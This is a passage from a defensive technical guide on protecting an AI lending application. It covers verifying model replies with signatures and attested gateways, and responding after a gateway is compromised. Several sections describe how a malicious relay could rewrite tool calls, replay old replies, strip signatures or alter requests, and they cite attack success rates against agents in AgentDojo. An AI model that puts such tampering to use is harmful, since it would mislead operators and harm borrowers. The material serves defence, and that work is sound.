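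### Why a second model is a weaker check than it looks

Separate teams writing the same program can make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which limits how much reliability engineers gain by letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

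Language models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

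*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Disagreement between the models may still be a useful warning. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of the Colombian questions, but at least one of the 15 models was right on about nine-tenths of those, and on 98.4% of all the Colombian questions. A lawyer who reviewed every question on which the models disagreed would have seen most of the majority's mistakes, but probably also many questions the majority had answered correctly.

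A second model is even less useful when the data is false, because both models read the same false field. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents altered results from data tables, then let them check or try again. The agents got the right answer in 95 of 96 attempts when they had access to correct data, but in none when the second look returned the same false data.

Some of the false results would also pass a range check. In one example, the tool returned the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but attached it to the wrong store. The lender could likewise receive a genuine rate from a financial API, but for the wrong currency or loan length. The application should compare the label as well as the number, and a second model should have its own access to the original source.

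### Fields worth the cost

A second source is worth paying for if it costs less than the losses it is likely to prevent. The 21-day error described earlier affected 840 loans. If correcting each one costs $100 in staff time, the total is $84,000, excluding refunds. A second benchmark feed costing $5,000 a year would pay for itself if it had more than about a 6% chance each year of preventing such an error, whether an attacker or an ordinary fault caused it.

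The publisher's website may offer the same rate for nothing, which makes the decision easier. Other fields are more expensive to check:

| Field | Best comparison | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rate | The publisher's own figure, plus an independent feed if the lender needs a majority | Each morning and after each announcement |
| Provision that decides whether a loan is valid | Official text for the date of the loan | When the law or the API's text, dates or status change |
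| Legal deadline in a borrower's notice | Official text | Before the lender changes the notice |
| Court ruling the lender relies on | A second citator and the court's records | Before using the ruling in a dispute, and at regular intervals |
| Credit score | The debts and payments behind it, because another agency's score may honestly differ | For large loans and scores close to the lender's limit |
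| Background text, such as a summary of market news | Usually none | Only if it can change the loan's terms |

Staff can't check 2,000 credit scores a day by hand, so they should start with the 40 or so closest to the lender's cutoff, where a small false change is most likely to reverse the decision. An attacker could still make a larger change to a score far from the cutoff, so staff should also check a few other scores at random.

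## Proving that a reply came from the provider unchanged

Some parts of a reply can't be checked against a second source. If the model judges that a borrower can afford a loan, no official website publishes the right answer, and asking the model again may produce a different one. But the lender can still use a digital signature to check whether the reply is the one the provider sent, even if it passed through a gateway that an intruder controls.

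### Shared secrets and key pairs

Most webhooks, including OpenAI's, use one shared secret both to sign messages and to verify them, so a thief who copies the secret from the lender's server can forge event messages.

A digital signature uses two keys instead of one. The provider keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and publishes a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. To sign a message, the provider calculates its hash and combines it with the private key. The recipient calculates the hash of the received message and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash.

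A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message's hash is 4. The signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has changed the message so that its hash is 5, the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can recover the private key from those using ordinary computers.

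*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a valid signature lets the recipient detect changes to the message and attribute it to the holder of the private key. The lender's server needs only the public key, so a thief who copies everything on that server still can't forge a message. The lender must be sure that the public key belongs to the provider, because an attacker who can replace it with their own can sign any message and the server will accept it.

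Google uses both methods. According to Google's *웹훅*, the Korean edition of its webhook guide, a webhook registered for a whole project uses a shared secret. If the application supplies the webhook address with an individual request instead, Google signs the message with a private key and publishes the public key. The second method is safer for an operator worried about secrets stored on its server. Google lets an operator cancel a shared secret immediately or after 24 hours. An operator whose secret has been stolen should check which option it is using, because a thief could keep forging messages during the 24 hours.

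Financial services vary in the same way. Stripe signs its event messages with a shared secret, while Plaid, which connects applications to bank accounts, signs them with a private key. But a service that signs event messages doesn't necessarily sign its ordinary replies. The lender should ask its financial provider whether it signs the benchmark rate or relies on TLS to protect it.

### What model providers sign

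As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to sign ordinary model replies in a way that customers can check. Luo and colleagues report that providers attach no such signature. In *Feature request*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a way to prove to outsiders that a text came from OpenAI, and nobody who answered named an existing method.

One person in the thread objected that thousands of servers, some run by other companies, would need access to the signing key. The user replied that a separate, better-guarded service could sign the replies afterwards. The critic also asked why offering signatures would make OpenAI more money, which may be the harder objection to answer.

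Anthropic's replies contain a field called "signature", but its purpose isn't to prove that a reply is unchanged. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says the field holds Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. When an application sends the reasoning back in a later request, Anthropic's API uses the field to verify that Claude produced it. On the newest models, the API also checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this is meant to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train other models.

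Anthropic runs this check on what the customer sends, so the customer can't use it to confirm that a reply is genuine. The lender makes one call per loan file and never sends reasoning back, so it would never trigger the check. In a longer conversation, an attacker on the gateway could pass the check by restoring the original messages before forwarding them.

Some small providers already sign their replies. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined together with no separators. Without separators, somebody could move the last few words of the prompt to the start of the output without changing the signed text. A customer would notice this when checking the signature against its own copy of the prompt, which an outsider who sees only the altered version can't do.

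### Signing a tool call

Luo and colleagues designed a scheme called sign-c for applications that use a relay. One program at the provider signs replies, and another beside the application checks them. For the lender, it would work as follows:

1. The lender's program signs the request and sends it through the relay. The provider's program checks that signature before passing the request to the model.
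2. The provider's program takes the parts of the model's reply that determine what the application will do: each tool call's identifier, name and inputs, in order, and the code that gives the reason the model stopped. It puts these into a standard form.
3. It signs a short record, *b* = (*s*, *t*, H(*q*), H(*c*)), where *s* is the session number, *t* is the turn number, and H(*q*) and H(*c*) are the hashes of the request and the tool calls in standard form.
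4. The lender's program builds the same record from its own request and the reply it received. It lets the application act only if the signature is valid and all four parts match. If not, the error shows whether somebody rewrote the tool call, changed the request or reused an old reply.

The standard form is needed because relays often reformat a reply in harmless ways. These two tool calls have the same meaning:

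`{"amount": 400000, "rate": 6.00}`

`{ "rate": 6.00, "amount": 400000 }`

An honest relay may reorder the fields in a reply or add spaces, which changes the hash of the raw text and makes a signature over that text fail. In tests, this happened as soon as a relay reordered one field. Hashing a standard form of the reply avoids the problem, because the standard form ignores field order and extra spaces. Changing a value, such as 6.00 to 6.25, still produces a different hash.

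The session and turn numbers prevent replay, in which an attacker resends an old signed reply. Suppose a relay saved a genuine reply from last month, when the benchmark rate was 4.25%, that set a loan's rate at 6.25%. The relay can't reuse it for today's loan file, because the session number and the request's hash are different. Within a conversation, the turn number stops the relay from answering the fifth request with the reply to the third.

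The lender's program fetches the public key directly from the provider's website over TLS, because a key sent by the relay could be the relay's own. If the lender's network sends all traffic through the relay, the key has to be built into the checking program, and the lender must get that program from a source the relay doesn't control.

The program also needs confirmation, from the same trusted source, that the provider signs every reply, so that it can treat a missing signature as a failure. Otherwise, a relay could remove the signature and pass the reply off as one from a provider that doesn't sign its replies. The relay can still stop forwarding messages, but the lender would notice that.

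### How the scheme performed

The researchers ran the signing program themselves on new-api, the relay software they had used for their attacks. The scheme rejected all 411 altered replies from their programming tasks. In the AgentDojo simulations with Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the attack's average success rate from 74.6% to zero. With the scheme in place, the agent completed 80.9% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack. This may be because rejecting a false reply doesn't recover the genuine one.

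The scheme wrongly rejected none of 694 honest AgentDojo replies, but the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would hold up eight or nine of the lender's 2,000 files a day. The test covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. It did not cover replies that arrive in pieces or relays that convert one provider's format into another's, as many gateways do, so an operator should try the scheme on its own traffic before letting it block anything.

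The extra work took a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the median time the model took to answer. The percentage is low partly because the model took nearly 18 seconds. For a one-second call, the extra work would take about 0.3% of the time, but the lender's total would still be about six seconds a day.

The scheme's main gap is that it doesn't protect ordinary prose. The lender's loan amount, term and interest rate are in the tool call, so a relay couldn't change them. But the relay could delete a warning about the borrower's debts from the explanation that a clerk reads before approving the loan. A chatbot that only answers borrowers' questions makes no tool calls, so the signature would protect none of its advice. Agents that run code written in the body of a reply would need a version of the standard form that includes the code.

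### Signing the prose too

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing the whole reply, including the prose, together with a hash of the request. Many applications receive a reply in pieces while the model is still writing it, so AEX links the pieces in a chain of hashes, like the one that protects an append-only log. The first link depends on the request, and the provider signs the last one, so any change to the pieces or their order makes the signature invalid. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, so if the connection drops, the client knows which part of the text is genuine.

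This protects more text than sign-c but tolerates fewer harmless changes. AEX ignores the order of fields and treats 1 and 1.0 as the same number, but a gateway that merges two pieces of a reply breaks the signature. Guan proposes that trusted gateways sign a receipt for each change they make. The lender would then have to protect the gateway's signing key as well, since an intruder who had it could sign a receipt for a false change.

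An application that acts before the final signature arrives loses much of the protection. Xie and colleagues point out that a coding agent may start on a tool call before the rest of the reply arrives. The lender can easily wait for the full reply, because it doesn't need an answer on a loan file within a second.

VeriRouter covers relays that choose which model answers a request. The provider signs the request and the reply, which takes 3.84 milliseconds on average. The relay also proves mathematically that it followed approved rules when it chose the model and added instructions, without revealing the rules. The proofs add about 4 seconds to a reply if the relay chooses a model for every turn, and 0.11 seconds if it keeps the same model for the whole conversation. Yao and colleagues assume that providers are honest and that an independent auditor has approved the rules. The lender asks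 for one model by name, so it has little use for the proofs.

### A gateway in protected hardware

Unlike all of these schemes, AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues presented in June 2026, does not need the provider's help. It runs the forwarding software in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement containing the hash of the software running there.

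The lender would first review the forwarding software's source code, build the software from it and save the software's hash. At the start of each session, a small program running beside the lender's application would request an attestation from the enclave that includes a fresh random number and the enclave's certificate. If the hash, the number and the certificate were correct, the program would send the loan file over a TLS connection that ended inside the enclave. The enclave would forward the request to one of a fixed list of provider addresses and return the reply unchanged.

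The rest of the gateway, including logins and billing, stays outside the enclave and has no access to the text of the request or reply. A thief with the gateway's administrator key could still stop the service but could not change an interest rate in a reply. In tests, four kinds of relay attack, including altering tool calls and stealing secrets, worked on an ordinary relay, but AEGIS blocked them all.

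However, the provider keys also stay outside the enclave, so an intruder could copy them and use any write permissions they carry to change stored documents. The enclave also can't convert or filter replies, because it has to pass on exactly what it receives. An operator that uses its gateway for those jobs would have to move them into the application.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding software took 3.7 milliseconds without the enclave, so the protection added about 2 milliseconds. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB one, which might matter to a lender that sends scanned documents.

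The lender has to trust the company that makes the hardware and vouches for the attestations. In the prototype, which uses Nitro Enclaves, that company is Amazon. If somebody stole the key used to sign attestations, a false enclave could pass the check. Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware is sound, and leave out attacks that deduce secrets from physical signals or the processor's behaviour. Other researchers have used such attacks to break Intel's enclaves.

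The operator also has to trust its review of the code. The part that handles the text is only 851 lines long, and the researchers planted ten flaws in it to test whether AI agents could review it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, but a malicious author might hide a flaw more carefully. The machine's administrator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a reply, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

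Commercial gateways of this type exist. Phala, which runs one, warns that a successful check identifies a reviewed version of the software only if the customer compares the result with an independently obtained list of reviewed versions. Without that list, the customer knows that genuine hardware is running some program, but not whether the program is safe.

Providers could also use protected hardware. Cai and colleagues propose running the model itself in an enclave, which would give customers evidence of which model produced a reply, whereas a signature shows only which model the provider named. Using an enclave would again need the provider's cooperation.

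### Proposals for wider use

Customers benefit most from signatures, but providers would have to do much of the work, and some relays would lose the chance to cheat. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that a defence must therefore suit the interests of users, relays and providers. It combines existing cryptographic tools in stages, each designed to bring its adopters some immediate benefit. The paper reports a prototype that works with LiteLLM and improves users' privacy with an acceptable loss of speed. This approach seems more realistic than waiting for every provider to start signing at once, though a prototype can't show whether the incentives would work in practice.

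A common standard would save each provider from inventing its own format. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes one based on the systems that help mail servers detect forged email. A provider would attach a signature, called a seal, to each reply. The seal would cover:

- the provider's name and the model's name
- a random number that the client chose for this request
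- a hash of the request
- the time of signing
- the exact content of the reply.

A signed public register would list each provider's keys, models and approved addresses. Each provider would also publish a hash of its keys under its own internet domain, so an attacker who took over the register couldn't add a false key unnoticed. A provider could declare that it seals everything, and clients would then treat a missing seal as a failure.

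The seal would also expose a relay that charges for one model and uses a cheaper one. The relay could pass on the cheaper model's seal, but that seal includes the model's name. If the relay removed the seal, the check would fail, and the relay couldn't forge another without the provider's private key.

If a relay changed the request, the check would report the change but not reject the reply, because many relays add instructions for legitimate reasons. The lender has no such relay, so it should treat a changed request as a failure. Otherwise, an attacker could change the benchmark rate in the prompt to 4.25% and return a genuine reply that sets the loan's rate at 6.25%.

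The proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft, not an internet standard. Anyone can submit this kind of working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version is dated August 7, 2026, and expires on February 8, 2027, unless a new version replaces it. Flores intends the proposal to become a standard, but the IETF's record of the previous version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, lists no responsible director and no formal route to publication. The IETF (2026) also published Flores's patent disclosure for that version, which companies may want to examine before using the design.

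Competing drafts include *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), which proposes signed receipts that clients check with a key obtained separately, and *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), which includes signed tool calls. Operators have no reason yet to build their applications around any one draft.

### When a genuine reply is wrong

A signature shows where a reply came from, not whether it is correct. If a thief has used a valid key to change the stored lending policy, the provider will produce wrong loan terms and sign them. Including a hash of the request doesn't help, because the request contains only the name of the document store, not the policy.

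The same is true of false data. If someone changes the benchmark rate in the financial provider's database, the provider will sign 4.25% as readily as 4.00%. An attacker who has breached the provider may be able to change what it signs or steal the private key. If the key is stolen, Flores's draft tells clients to reject every seal made with it, whatever the date, because a thief can put any date on a seal.

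That rule has a drawback for customers who keep signed replies as evidence. A provider could disown an embarrassing reply by claiming that somebody had stolen its key, and an outsider couldn't tell whether this was true. Flores recommends saving the result of the check and the register used for it when the reply arrives.

Even a correct check is useless if an attacker controls the software that runs it. An infected library inside the lender's application could report that every signature is valid, or change the rate after the check. The lender should run the check in a separate program, which then passes the tool call straight to the loan system.

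### What an operator can do without the provider's help

The simplest remedy is to connect directly to the provider. TLS then protects the whole connection, and no relay or gateway can change the reply. The lender uses only one model for its loan files, so it would lose little. It would have to store the provider's key in the application, which makes narrow permissions more important.

A company with dozens of applications may still want a gateway. It can check important replies against the provider's copy before acting on them. OpenAI's sample code for webhooks does something similar. The event message contains only the reply's identifier, which the application uses to fetch the text from OpenAI. The lender could fetch each reply over a connection that bypasses the gateway, using a read-only key that the gateway doesn't hold, and compare the two versions. This protects prose as well as tool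 calls, but adds 2,000 requests a day.

The lender must also check that the stored request matches the one it sent. An intruder on the gateway could use the lender's own key to ask the model for a loan at 6.25%, then pass on that reply with its identifier. OpenAI's stored reply would match the one the lender received, but the stored request would differ from the one the lender sent. The method works only if the provider stores replies and lets the customer fetch them, and it fails if a relay uses its own provider account.

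The lender could also run its own signing program on a separate machine between its gateway and the provider. An intruder on the gateway couldn't forge the signatures, but the signing machine would handle every loan file as plain text and would need at least as much protection as the gateway. An attested gateway avoids some of that risk but takes more work to set up and review.

| Compromise | Would a provider signature expose it? | What an operator can use today |
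|---|---|---|
| A relay or gateway changes a tool call | Yes | A direct connection, an attested gateway or a comparison with the provider's copy |
| A relay or gateway changes prose | Only if the signature covers the whole reply | The same three remedies |
| A relay or gateway changes the request | Yes, if the signature includes a hash of the request | A direct connection, an attested gateway or a comparison with the stored request |
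| A changed setting sends calls to a false server | Yes, if that server edits or invents the reply | A firewall that allows only named providers |
| An infected library changes replies inside the application | Only if a separate program checks the signature and carries out the action | Fixed package versions and a separate program that checks each action |
| A thief forges event messages with a stolen shared secret | Yes, if the provider switches to a private key | A request for the current record before acting |
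| A thief changes a stored prompt or document with a valid key | No | Narrow permissions and regular comparison with approved copies |
| Somebody puts false data in the provider's database | No | A second, independent source |
| An attacker breaches the model provider | Not reliably | Control questions and fixed rules that check each action |

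## Containing a compromise and repairing its effects

No set of checks catches everything, so the lender needs a plan for responding to altered replies. Suppose a clerk finds a loan at 6.25% on a day when the benchmark is 4.00%, which makes the correct rate 6.00%. The provider's copy of the reply contains 6.00%, and an engineer finds a callback on the gateway that nobody at the lender installed. The lender must shut the intruder out, then find and correct every loan the intruder changed.

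NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the third revision of its guide to handling attacks, separates containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes malicious software and closes the attacker's ways in. It also notes that response and recovery usually used to take a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

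### Five steps in order

1. **Hold every action that depends on the suspect service.** The application stops approving loans, entering terms and paying out money, and new files wait in a queue. This comes first because it limits the harm at once, destroys no evidence and is easy to undo. The hold must also cover replies that have already arrived but that the application hasn't yet acted on.
2. **Save the evidence.** Staff copy the replies as the application received them, the gateway's logs, settings and code, the list of installed packages, and every stored object with its date. They put the copies where the gateway can't change them. The later steps will overwrite or delete much of this material.
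3. **Switch to a separate route.** The new route should share no key and no gateway with the old one. For the lender, that could be a direct connection to the model provider under a second account. With this route ready, the lender can revoke all the old keys without causing a long outage.
4. **Revoke and replace the keys from a clean machine.** A clean machine is one that has never run the suspect software or held the stolen credentials. If an engineer creates the new keys on an infected laptop, the thief may have them within minutes.
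5. **Restore stored objects from approved versions.** This comes after the keys, because a thief who still has write access could change the objects again.

NIST recommends recording each action staff take during the response and protecting those records from changes. Saved logs also need protection because they may contain secrets, such as the readable API keys that LiteLLM found in its gateway's logs in March 2026.

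The separate route needs testing in advance. In February 2026, LiteLLM found that some follow-up requests to OpenAI's models failed when its gateway sent them through a different organisation's key. Those requests contained encrypted items from earlier replies, and the items worked only with the organisation that had created them. New requests were unaffected. The lender makes one call per file, so it wouldn't have this problem, but an operator with long conversations might have to restart them on the new route.

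### Revoking every key at once

Trivy, the security scanner that LiteLLM believes led to its own March 2026 compromise, shows the risk of replacing keys gradually. According to Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, attackers took a powerful access token in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. An advisory in GCVE, a public database of software flaws, adds that the team didn't revoke all the credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets.

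On March 19, the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for one of Trivy's tools to malicious code and published an infected version of the scanner. The infected LiteLLM packages appeared five days later.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* concludes that an organisation should revoke all its credentials at once before issuing replacements. Engineers normally issue the replacements first. For routine replacement, OpenAI tells customers to create a new key, switch the application to it, check that it works and then revoke the old one. This avoids an interruption, but a stolen key keeps working until the final step. OpenAI advises customers to replace a leaked key immediately, review the account's usage and contact the company for further investigation.

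If the lender has 40 keys and an engineer needs three minutes to revoke each by hand, the job takes two hours. A script prepared in advance could do most of it in about a minute. Staff working by hand should start with keys that can create other keys, read stored secrets or change permissions, because a thief can use those to undo the rest of the work.

Organisations should revoke more keys than those they know were stolen. After the March attack, LiteLLM found that all the steps in its build system had shared one environment, so a compromised component could reach credentials meant for other steps. In October, according to Wang, the company traced every token it believed the attacker could have accessed, but decided to revoke every token for every internal system and supplier. It also removed all members from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident was safe.

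Two-factor login would not have stopped the October attacker. The stolen GitHub token was issued after its owner had completed the second check, and GitHub didn't require that check again before sensitive actions. The lender should therefore end all open sessions and revoke all access tokens, as well as change passwords.

Suppliers may also hold copies of the lender's keys. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes six suppliers that reported leaks of secrets within about a week in October. Zeabur, which hosts applications, replaced its credentials after a breach in August but missed administrator tokens that had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. In October, an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million records of customers' settings, where API keys are usually stored. Zeabur is closing by the end of the year.

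Another host, Railway, told every customer to replace all the secrets stored in their application settings and paused all deployments while it investigated. An operator that can update its application only through such a host might have to wait for deployments to resume before finishing its own repairs. The lender should therefore keep its separate route, and the keys for it, with a different company.

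### New keys in an old gateway

Engineers under pressure may revoke and replace a stolen provider key and restart the gateway while the intruder's code is still on it. That code can then read the new key too. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malicious October release stole the provider keys stored in the gateway and ran every time Python started, so restarting an infected machine would have run it again.

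LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database with a secret called the salt key, but this may not protect them. Obsidian Security points out that an intruder who can run code on the gateway can also read the salt key and the database password. If the lender encrypts its new provider keys with the old salt key, an intruder who gets back into the database can decrypt them.

The lender should build a new gateway on a new machine, from a version it has checked, with a new master key, salt key and database password. It should add the new provider keys only after that. It can disconnect the old machine from the network and keep it as evidence. Rebuilding takes longer than deleting the malicious files, but it doesn't depend on finding all of them.

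### Alterations that outlast the key

Replacing every key does not undo the thief's changes. An altered lending policy stays in the vector store, and the application still reads it with the new key. A changed prompt, a false backup address or a webhook that the thief added also stays in effect.

A software update may also leave the alteration in place. LiteLLM lets administrators add custom safety checks, small programs that run on every request. Flaws in older versions let other users install them too. Updating LiteLLM closes the flaws, but a malicious check installed earlier could remain in the database. Obsidian Security advises operators to update, then review every administrator account, custom check and callback, compare the gateway's code with a trusted copy, and finally replace credentials.

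NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. If a thief changed the lending policy 21 days ago and the lender backs up its documents every night, the last 21 backups all contain the false version. The lender needs the approved copy, which it can identify by the hash it saved when staff signed off on the policy.

The safest way to repair a vector store is to create a new one from the approved documents and point the application at it. The new store will not contain any documents the thief added, and the old one remains available as evidence.

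### How long to wait before revoking a key

NIST advises organisations to balance quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker or investigating further. Some organisations let an attacker continue in an isolated copy of their systems to learn more. NIST says to discuss the plan with lawyers first, and warns that delaying containment can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems.

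The lender can avoid most of this conflict by copying the gateway's logs and memory before revoking a key, because an intruder who notices the revocation may start deleting files. The provider's audit log and usage records should still be available afterward.

Fifteen minutes is a reasonable limit on how long the lender delays revoking a key to save evidence. The worst thefts have run up charges of about $100,000 in a day, or roughly $1,000 in 15 minutes. If the key can only send requests, that is close to the full cost of the delay, because loans and payments are already on hold. A key that can edit stored objects or create other keys is more dangerous, so the lender should revoke it at once, even if some evidence is lost. It should do the same for any key if the intruder is already deleting records.

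Waiting for days is much harder to justify, because the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the October release of LiteLLM.

The lender can also lose time because nobody available has permission to act. In October, LiteLLM took almost an hour longer to remove the infected container images than to freeze the Python package, because it had to wake the people with access to the images. At least two people on call should be able to revoke each of the lender's important keys.

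### Failing closed or offering a reduced service

Holding everything is right for the first hour, when the lender doesn't know what the intruder has changed. After that, the lender has to weigh the harm a full stop causes against the harm from the errors it prevents.

Suppose each file delayed by a day costs the lender $10 in staff time and lost business, so a full day's stop costs $20,000. Without the stop, about 40 loans would get a rate 0.25 points too high. Correcting them would cost $100 each, or $4,000 in total, plus small refunds. If the wrong rate were the only danger, stopping would cost more than carrying on and fixing the loans later.

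If an intruder sends one $400,000 loan to a false account, the lender may never recover the money, and would lose as much as 20 days of delay would cost. The lender should therefore keep payments on hold longer than anything else.

A reduced service is often the best trade-off. The lender could let the application draft loan terms over the separate route, have its gate recalculate every rate, and ask a clerk to approve each payment against the borrower's verified account. A chatbot that answers borrowers' questions could give a telephone number instead. These arrangements need an end date, because a hurried workaround can otherwise become a permanent part of the live system. NIST suggests deciding in advance whether a measure is an emergency fix to remove within hours, a temporary one to remove within, for example, two weeks, or a permanent solution.

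### Finding the exposure window

The exposure window is the period in which replies may have been wrong because of the compromise. It starts at the last time the lender can show that the system was not compromised. It ends when the application stopped acting on suspect replies, which may be after staff revoked the key.

Different parts of the system will have different last good checks:

| Part of the system | Last check the lender can trust | Days before discovery |
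|---|---|---|
| Lending policy | Hash matched this morning | 0 |
| Gateway settings | Hash matched last night | 1 |
| Application packages | Versions matched the approved list | 7 |
| Gateway code | Engineers installed a verified copy | 21 |

The lender has to use the oldest of these, so the window is 21 days and contains 42,000 files. If it later finds a trustworthy, clean copy of the gateway's code from nine days ago, it can shorten the window to nine days and 18,000 files. But it should first consider whether the intruder could have changed the code and then restored it.

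The date of the first complaint is a poor starting point for reviewing affected files. If a borrower first complained on day 19, the lender might check only the files from days 19 to 21. With 40 altered files a day, it would find 120 but miss the 720 from days 1 to 18.

The date of a supplier's announcement can be just as misleading. PingCAP, which runs a database service called TiDB Cloud, disclosed on October 19, 2026, that somebody had used stolen credentials to copy its internal data. The copying took place between September 9 and October 7, according to Heaton, so a customer who searched only from the announcement onwards would have missed all of it.

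Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. LiteLLM posted updates during its October investigation, and Wang writes that parts of them later proved inaccurate or incomplete. The lender should start with a wide time window and narrow it only when it has evidence.

### What a clean sample leaves open

Staff can't read 42,000 files, so they might check a random sample. If they check 300 and find nothing wrong, the highest share of altered files that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

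1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

About 420 altered files could therefore remain. If the sample contains one altered file, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 660 files. Sampling is even less useful if the attacker changed very few files. If only ten of the 42,000 were altered, staff would have to read about 10,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A random sample also contains few files of any rare type. If loans above $1 million make up 4% of the total, the window contains 1,680 of them but the sample contains only about 12. Even if all 12 are clean, up to 22% of the large loans in the window, or about 370, could plausibly have been altered. The lender should take a separate sample of these loans or check them all.

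A program can check the interest rate in all 42,000 files, so sampling is unnecessary. It applies the gate's rule to each file, using the official benchmark for the date and time of the loan. This takes very little computing time and finds all 840 wrong rates. The official figures must come from a source that the intruder couldn't reach.

Other fields need different methods:

| Field | How to check it | Which files |
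|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | Recalculate it from the official benchmark | All |
| Loan amount | Compare it with the borrower's application | All |
| Account that received the money | Compare it with the verified account | All loans paid out |
| Cited legal provisions | Compare them with the texts a lawyer approved | All |
| List of the borrower's debts | Send the file to the model again over the separate route | All, if the price is acceptable |
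| Judgment that the borrower can afford the loan | Ask a member of staff to review it | A random sample, all large loans and those close to the limit |

Sending every file to the model again may be relatively inexpensive. If each file uses 9,000 input tokens and the provider charges $5 per million, 42,000 files cost about $1,900, plus the charge for the replies. Reviewing the differences costs more. If each run independently misses a debt in 1% of files, the results of two runs will differ on about 830 files even without tampering. At five minutes per file, reviewing them takes about 69 hours.

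The repeat run should use the lending policy and benchmark from the original date. Otherwise, the lender will mistake ordinary changes since then for signs of tampering.

### Following the copies

By the time the lender finds a wrong rate, other systems may have copied it. An investigator can start with the altered files, list everything that any program or person produced from them, then list everything produced from those results, and continue until nothing new appears. In symbols, if *S*₀ is the set of altered records, each round gives

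*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ + everything made from a record in *S*ₙ

The search is complete when *S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ. It works only if the lender recorded which files each report or program used. Where those records are missing, the lender has to treat everything produced during the window as suspect.

The application can still serve a false answer from its cache after the lender has repaired everything else. Staff should empty the whole cache, since the application can regenerate the answers.

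A monthly report may include the average interest rate or the expected income from new loans. The error in the average rate may be tiny, but the expected income would be too high by $840,000 a year. The lender should recalculate these figures and tell everyone who received the old ones.

Some AI agents save notes for later conversations. If an agent incorrectly noted that the lender adds 2.25 points to the benchmark, it would keep using that note after staff restored the correct policy. The lender should delete notes written during the exposure window and any later notes based on them. If the notes have no dates, it may have to clear the agent's entire memory.

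If developers fine-tuned a model on loan files from the period of the compromise, deleting the bad examples from the training data won't change that model. They should return to the previous model or train a new one on corrected files.

### Correcting loans, payments and filings

The lender should correct the rates on the 840 loans before it works out the refunds, because the wrong interest continues to build up by about $2,300 a day. A month spent preparing perfect letters to borrowers would add roughly $69,000. For each loan, the refund is

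balance × 0.25% × days ÷ 365

A borrower with a $400,000 loan who paid the wrong rate for 40 days would get back about $110. The lender may also owe interest on that money or have to repay late fees that the higher payments caused.

Errors in the borrower's favour are harder to correct. If the intruder had lowered some rates to 5.75%, the borrowers would have signed contracts at that rate. The lender usually couldn't raise it without their agreement and might have to accept the loss.

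The loan system doesn't list everyone who was harmed. Some applicants may have turned down an offer at 6.25% that they would have accepted at 6.00%. Others may have been refused because an intruder added a debt to the model's reply. The lender should rerun declined and abandoned applications as well as completed loans, and write to anyone whose result changes.

If a payment went to the wrong account, staff should call the bank without waiting for the investigation to finish, because the chance of recovering the money falls quickly once the recipient moves it. Corrections also have to reach anyone who received the original data. For the lender, this might include credit agencies, investors who bought some of the loans, and regulators who received reports based on that data.

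Each correction should keep the old value in the record and add the new value, the reason and the date. Overwriting 6.25% with 6.00% would destroy evidence and make the refund hard to explain to an auditor.

### Whom to tell, and by when

The provider should be among the first to know. NIST notes that a service provider may detect an attack sooner than its customers because it can compare events across many customers, so one customer's report may help protect others. NIST also advises organisations to follow their own procedures in notifying the police and regulators. Arrests sometimes follow, and Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack on LiteLLM.

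**The European Union.** The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms, though not every company that only makes loans. A firm has to report a major incident in three stages:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
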